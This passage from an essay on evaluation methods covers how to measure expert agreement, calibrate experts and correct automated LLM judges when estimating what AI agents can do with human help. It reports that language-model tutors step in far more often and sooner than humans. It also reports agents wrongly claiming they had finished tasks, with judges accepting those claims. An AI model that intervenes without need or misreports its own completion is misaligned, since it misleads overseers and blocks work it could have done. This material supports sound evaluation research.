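To measure how much results depend on the expert, researchers could save 100 lists of 16 proposals each from assisted runs and have six qualified experts judge them separately. Each expert would mark every proposal as progress or not and give a short reason. Because all six would see the same lists, differences between their marks would come from the experts, not the agent. To measure each expert's inconsistency, researchers would have them judge ten of the lists again a few days later, without warning.

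Saved lists can't show where a run would have gone after a different choice, so each expert also oversees complete runs, perhaps three on each of four tasks. The researchers should pick tasks with known unaided success rates, including at least one that the agent rarely completes. They can then compare each expert's estimate with the others' and with the known rate.

At 15 seconds per proposal, the saved lists would take each expert about seven hours, and twelve runs of ten steps would take another eight. A large laboratory can spare two working days per person, but six experts would give only a rough estimate of how much experts differ. Even with no random variation between runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.5 times the observed one.

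A larger panel can divide the work so that no expert has to judge everything. In *Integrating Domain Adaptation and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Saline-Alkali Land Reclamation Planning* (2026), 31 experts from 22 institutes scored plans written by four AI systems. Five or six of them judged each set of plans, presented in random order without the systems' names. The researchers averaged the scores to compare the systems but kept the individual ratings, so they could still estimate how much the experts agreed.

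The analysis has to account for experts who judge many items. In *StudentBench* (2026), a comparison of AI tutors, 51 experts wrote 2,028 reviews. When the researchers accounted for the same experts writing multiple reviews, some differences between models were no longer statistically significant, including one between Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of proposals on which two experts give the same mark, but two experts who accept nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by calculating (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula but calculates chance agreement differently. Kappa and AC1 can differ widely even when raw agreement is the same, as in this example,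 where it is 86% in both rows.

| Share each expert accepts | Both accept | Both reject | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 43% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 83% | 3% | 0.22 | 0.83 |

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* uses AC1 for this reason, since most of the data analyses its reviewers judged had passed. But the low kappa in the second row is also useful, because it shows that the two experts hardly agree on which proposals are bad. Of every ten proposals that one expert rejects, the other rejects only three. Evaluators should publish the counts along with whichever statistic they choose.

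Kappa and AC1 in this form treat every disagreement as equally serious, which suits expert best-of-N poorly because the experts choose positions on a ranked list. Quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its distance, so a gap of three positions counts nine times as much as a gap of one. But it gives a disagreement between positions 1 and 2 the same weight as one between positions 15 and 16, although the first changes the estimate by a factor of 3 and the second by only 13%.

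A better approach is to convert the positions to bits and use Krippendorff's alpha with squared differences. Alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, and it works with any number of experts, even if some of them skipped lists. In bits, the disagreement between positions 1 and 2 counts about 77 times as much as the one between positions 15 and 16. When an expert decides that no proposal is acceptable, there is no position to convert, so evaluators need to report those decisions separately.

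### Agreement without accuracy

Experts can agree because they share a mistake, or because something has pushed them towards the same answer. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI judge for teaching videos, reports agreement between experts (alpha) of 0.36 when they scored the videos blind and 0.47 when they had assistance. The assistance may have helped them notice what mattered, or it may have moved them all towards the same suggestions. Both values are below 0.667, a conventional minimum for reliable ratings.

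Correlation is an even weaker guide, because it ignores differences in standards. If one expert always scores a proposal one grade lower than another does, their scores correlate perfectly, but a fixed passing grade would give them different success rates. Conversely, two experts who each accept half of the proposals on a list get the same Expert Completion Ratio for that step, even if they accept opposite halves.

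Researchers can test how accurate an expert's judgement is by letting the agent continue alone from a saved proposal 50 times and counting the successes. A proposal that the expert rejected may lead to success as often as the one the expert chose. This test uses a lot of computing time and works only if the agent sometimes succeeds.

### Written criteria and blinding

Written criteria can bring experts' standards closer together. *The Promise and Limits of LLMs in Constructing Proofs and Hints* (Tithi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) studied AI-generated hints for the next step in a logic proof. Two experts refined the scoring criteria until they and a course instructor agreed on them. Two expert graders then used a scale from 1 to 4 and reached quadratic weighted kappas between 0.79 and 0.92. It seems likely that the graders had also worked on the criteria, in which case graders who had only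 read them would probably agree less.

For expert best-of-N, the criteria should settle the main points on which qualified experts disagree, such as whether harmless exploration counts as progress. Examples of borderline proposals would probably help more than a longer definition. But listing the expected steps would lead experts to reject unexpected routes, the same problem that makes milestone estimates too low.

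Evaluators can also hide information that might influence the expert. Someone who knows that the proposals come from a new flagship model may judge them more leniently. The displayed ranking can have a similar effect, so evaluators could shuffle the list and ask the expert to mark every acceptable proposal. The software would then carry out the marked proposal with the highest original rank and use that rank in the formula. The expert would have to read all 16 proposals at each step.

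Practice on tasks with known unaided success rates would show experts whether they are too strict or too lenient. This would help more with the Expert Completion Ratio than with expert best-of-N, where it would do little because the formula is badly biased even when the expert judges well. Evaluators should then test the experts on new tasks, since some may have learned to aim for a plausible total instead of judging each proposal.

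### Weighting experts by their record

Structured expert judgement is a set of formal procedures for collecting and combining experts' opinions. In one version, Cooke's Classical Model, experts first answer seed questions whose answers only the organisers know. For each question, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the answer 90% of the time. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Experts with high calibration scores and narrow ranges get more weight, and the organisers may exclude anyone who scores below a calibration threshold, often 0.05.

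Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 seed questions, and only 12 of the ranges contain the true answer. If the eight misses are evenly split between too high and too low, and the other 12 true answers fall evenly on either side of the expert's medians, the score is about 0.006, low enough to exclude the expert. This assumes the questions are independent. If they are so closely related that they provide only as much evidence as ten independent questions, the score rises to about 0.10 and the expert is kept.

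*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) finds that, because of dependence between seed questions, the 18 to 21 questions in each of three studies were worth only about 8 to 15 independent ones. Correcting for this raised the score of one expert on terrorism and conflict from 0.015 to 0.079, above the usual threshold. The correction changed the experts' weights but not which experts dominated, and it did not overturn the finding that the panel was poorly calibrated.

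These results show that organisers can measure differences between experts, but not that weighting improves the combined answer. Specialists have long disagreed about whether weighted panels do better than a plain average on new questions. Weighting also reduces the panel's effective size. If three equally variable experts have weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, their weighted average is only as precise as a plain average of about 1.5 experts, so the interval has to cover roughly twice as much variance from differences between experts as it would with equal weights.

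Weighting experts by their scores on seed questions has a further problem in tests of agents. Seed questions about an agent's success need tasks that it completes fairly often, but the estimate concerns a task that it almost never completes. An expert who judges routine server work well may be no better than the others at recognising a promising attack. It seems safer to use seed questions to find experts who need more training, give the rest equal weight, and report the result weighted by seed scores as a check.

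### How well automated judges match people

An automated judge is a language model that grades another model's work. It could mark thousands of proposals, and another team could run the same judge with the same instructions. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested such judges on 95 everyday tasks, such as analysing a spreadsheet or collecting the news, for which agents could use 527 software tools. The judge read the task, the key points a successful run had to satisfy, and the record of the run, then decided whether the agent had succeeded.

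When AI models judged runs by Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, their agreement with human graders ranged from 58.95% for DeepSeek-R1 to 81.05% for DeepSeek-V3. A vote among ten models agreed with the humans on 77.89% of tasks, which was three tasks fewer than the best judge. At least one of the ten matched the humans on 97.89% of tasks, but an evaluator can't know which judge to believe without already having the human answer.

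The agreement rate makes even the best judge look better than it was. Its published agreement, success rate and F1 score (a measure of how accurately it identified successes) fit only one set of counts:

| | Humans: success | Humans: failure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3: success | 62 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3: failure | 5 | 15 |

The judge passed 13 of the 28 runs that humans had failed. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only about 0.50 between the judge and the humans. A program that called every run a success would have agreed with the humans on 67 of the 95 tasks (70.5%), far more often than the worst judge did.

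In 45% of the disagreements that Mo and colleagues examined, the agent had wrongly assumed that it had finished the task or had access to some information, and the judge had accepted the assumption. A vote among models doesn't remove an error that most of them share. Similarly, Mouzouni (2026) proves in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* that with a single judge, more samples and more calls to the judge reduce random variation but don't change the judge's systematic bias.

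Automated judges are more useful for comparing agents than for estimating their success rates. When Mo and colleagues regraded all 12 agents' runs with a different judge, the ranking stayed almost the same. But the success rate of GPT-4.1 Mini fell from 44% to 32%, and several other agents' rates fell by more than ten percentage points. A stable ranking is not enough for a human-assisted estimate, which requires an accurate success rate.

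These judges graded finished runs, while expert best-of-N requires judgements about the next step. Tithi and colleagues came closer to that by having both human experts and a language model grade explanations of next-step hints. The quadratic weighted kappa between the model and the experts ranged from 0.16 to 0.59 across the four criteria. It was lowest for whether an explanation showed how the step would help with later work, which is the criterion closest to judging progress. The model gave an average of 2.47 out of 4 on that criterion, and the experts gave 1.66. However, the model graded the explanations rather than the steps, and newer models may do better.

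### Judges that step in too soon

Language models may also help more readily than people do. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, had human and language-model teachers watch a simulated student's reasoning appear 50 characters at a time. Each teacher could interrupt once with a message. On 30 brain teasers, four language models interrupted in 94% of cases, on average after 24% of the reasoning. Human teachers interrupted in 74% of cases, on average after 74% of the reasoning. On the six problems the student would have solved alone, the models interrupted 72% of the time and people 37%.

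A judge with the same tendency would often reject an agent's top proposal when the agent could have continued successfully from it. In expert best-of-N, this would lower the estimate and steer the run further from what the agent would have done alone.

In another condition, teachers saw the student's full reasoning and whether the answer was right before deciding whether to step in. The models then never interrupted on those six problems, while people interrupted about as often as before, sometimes only to confirm that the student was right. Someone overseeing a live run doesn't have this information, because the run hasn't ended. The study had only 50 human participants and involved tutoring, where a teacher may have good reasons to speak even if the student is right. Its results are a reason to test an automated overseer before using it, but they can't show how much the estimate of an agent's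 capability would change.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

A small sample of human labels can correct a judge's bias. The Rogan–Gladen formula uses two error rates from that sample: the share of real successes that the judge passes (the true positive rate) and the share of real failures that it passes (the false positive rate). The corrected success rate is

(share the judge passes − false positive rate)/(true positive rate − false positive rate).

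DeepSeek-V3 passed 62 of 67 real successes and 13 of 28 real failures, so its true positive rate was 92.5% and its false positive rate was 46.4%. If it passed 70% of 1,000 new runs by the same agent, the corrected success rate would be 51%. But 28 failures are too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 64%, which would put the corrected success rate between 64% and about 20%.

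Prediction-powered inference is a simpler alternative that doesn't use the two error rates. The evaluator takes the judge's average score over all the runs and adds the average human score minus the average judge score on the labelled runs. If the judge passes 70% of all runs, and the human pass rate on the labelled runs is 8 points below the judge's, the estimate is 62%.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the success rate and the judge's two error rates together, keeping the error rates within ranges calculated from the labelled sample. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all items alike. A version that groups items by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. A 30% reduction in squared error makes the typical error only about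 16% smaller, so evaluators still need good labels.

Correcting for a judge's errors is hardest when successes are rare. Suppose a judge passes 3% of all runs and 90% of real successes, and people find that it passed 2 of 100 failures. The corrected success rate is 1.1%. But 2 in 100 is compatible with a false positive rate between 0.2% and 7%, and any rate above 3% would make the corrected success rate negative. In this case, people should check every run that the judge passed and a random sample of the rest.

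Such a sample needs weights. *DepthBenchCAD* (2026), a benchmark based on edits to engineering designs, had two experts check 800 records without knowing which system produced them or the automated judge's verdict. The researchers weighted each record by the number of records it represented. For example, if a judge passes 900 runs and fails 100, and experts check 20 from each group, each checked pass represents 45 runs and each checked failure represents 5. If the experts find 18 real successes among the passes and 5 among the failures, the estimated success rate is 83.5%. Without weights, the estimate would be 57.5%.

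All these corrections treat the human labels as correct. If one expert labels the sample, the corrected judge will be as strict or lenient as that expert. The correction therefore applies one expert's standard to far more proposals, but it doesn't make the results depend less on which expert labels the sample. Reducing that dependence requires labels from several experts.

Shen and colleagues also assume that the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same model and are independent. Proposals from one assisted run are not independent, because each depends on earlier choices, so the evaluator should sample and analyse whole runs. The evaluator also needs new labels for each new agent, because a judge that was accurate about one model's mistakes may miss another's.

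### Choices that reviewers can't see

A panel that reviews the final report may not notice how much the result depends on earlier choices. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, analyses of the same question often reached opposing conclusions, and results varied far more between analyses than a single interval would suggest. Yet for 78% of a sample of 40 analyses, most reviewers found no major error. The reviewers had PhD-level training in statistics or related fields, but they did not agree closely with each other (average AC1 of 0.30).

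Assisted tests involve similar choices, such as whether to average probabilities or bits and whether to count failed runs as zero. A reader who sees only the final figure can't tell that the same runs could have produced an estimate several times higher or lower.

In the data-analysis study, the AI agents logged every analysis they tried, so the researchers could see where each reported result fell within the full range of results. An evaluator can show the same for an assisted test by choosing the main calculation in advance and also publishing the results of the other reasonable ones.

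### What a report has to include

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities, in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It initially covers chemical and biological benchmarks and is meant to make clear what a test measures, how developers ran it and how the results affected their decisions. A report of a human-assisted estimate also needs to describe what the expert did, because another team can't reconstruct that from the score.

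| What to publish | What another team can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every proposal, with its probability, its position and any duplicates | Have new experts judge the same lists, or apply a different formula |
| The expert's choice at each step and the reason for it | See where their own experts would have chosen differently |
| Every run, including failed and abandoned ones, and any repairs | Recalculate the estimate with failures counted as zero |
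| Model version, agent software, N, temperature, top-p, sorting rule and all limits | Repeat the test under the same conditions |
| How many experts took part, how the evaluators chose them, and whether they had seen a solution | Recruit similar experts |
| The written criteria, and the instructions and error rates of any automated judge | Apply the same standard of progress |
| The planned calculation and exclusions, dated before the first run | Check that the evaluators did not choose the rules after seeing the results |

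Experts should write down the reasons for their choices during the run, because afterwards they will know how it ended. If the evaluators exclude a run for a reason they had not planned, they should publish the estimate with and without that run.

Publishing the full record may be unsafe if the proposals include working attacks. The evaluators could then publish everything except the attacks and give the complete record to an outside reviewer under a confidentiality agreement. Readers could still recalculate the estimate from the positions of the chosen proposals, which reveal almost nothing about an attack.
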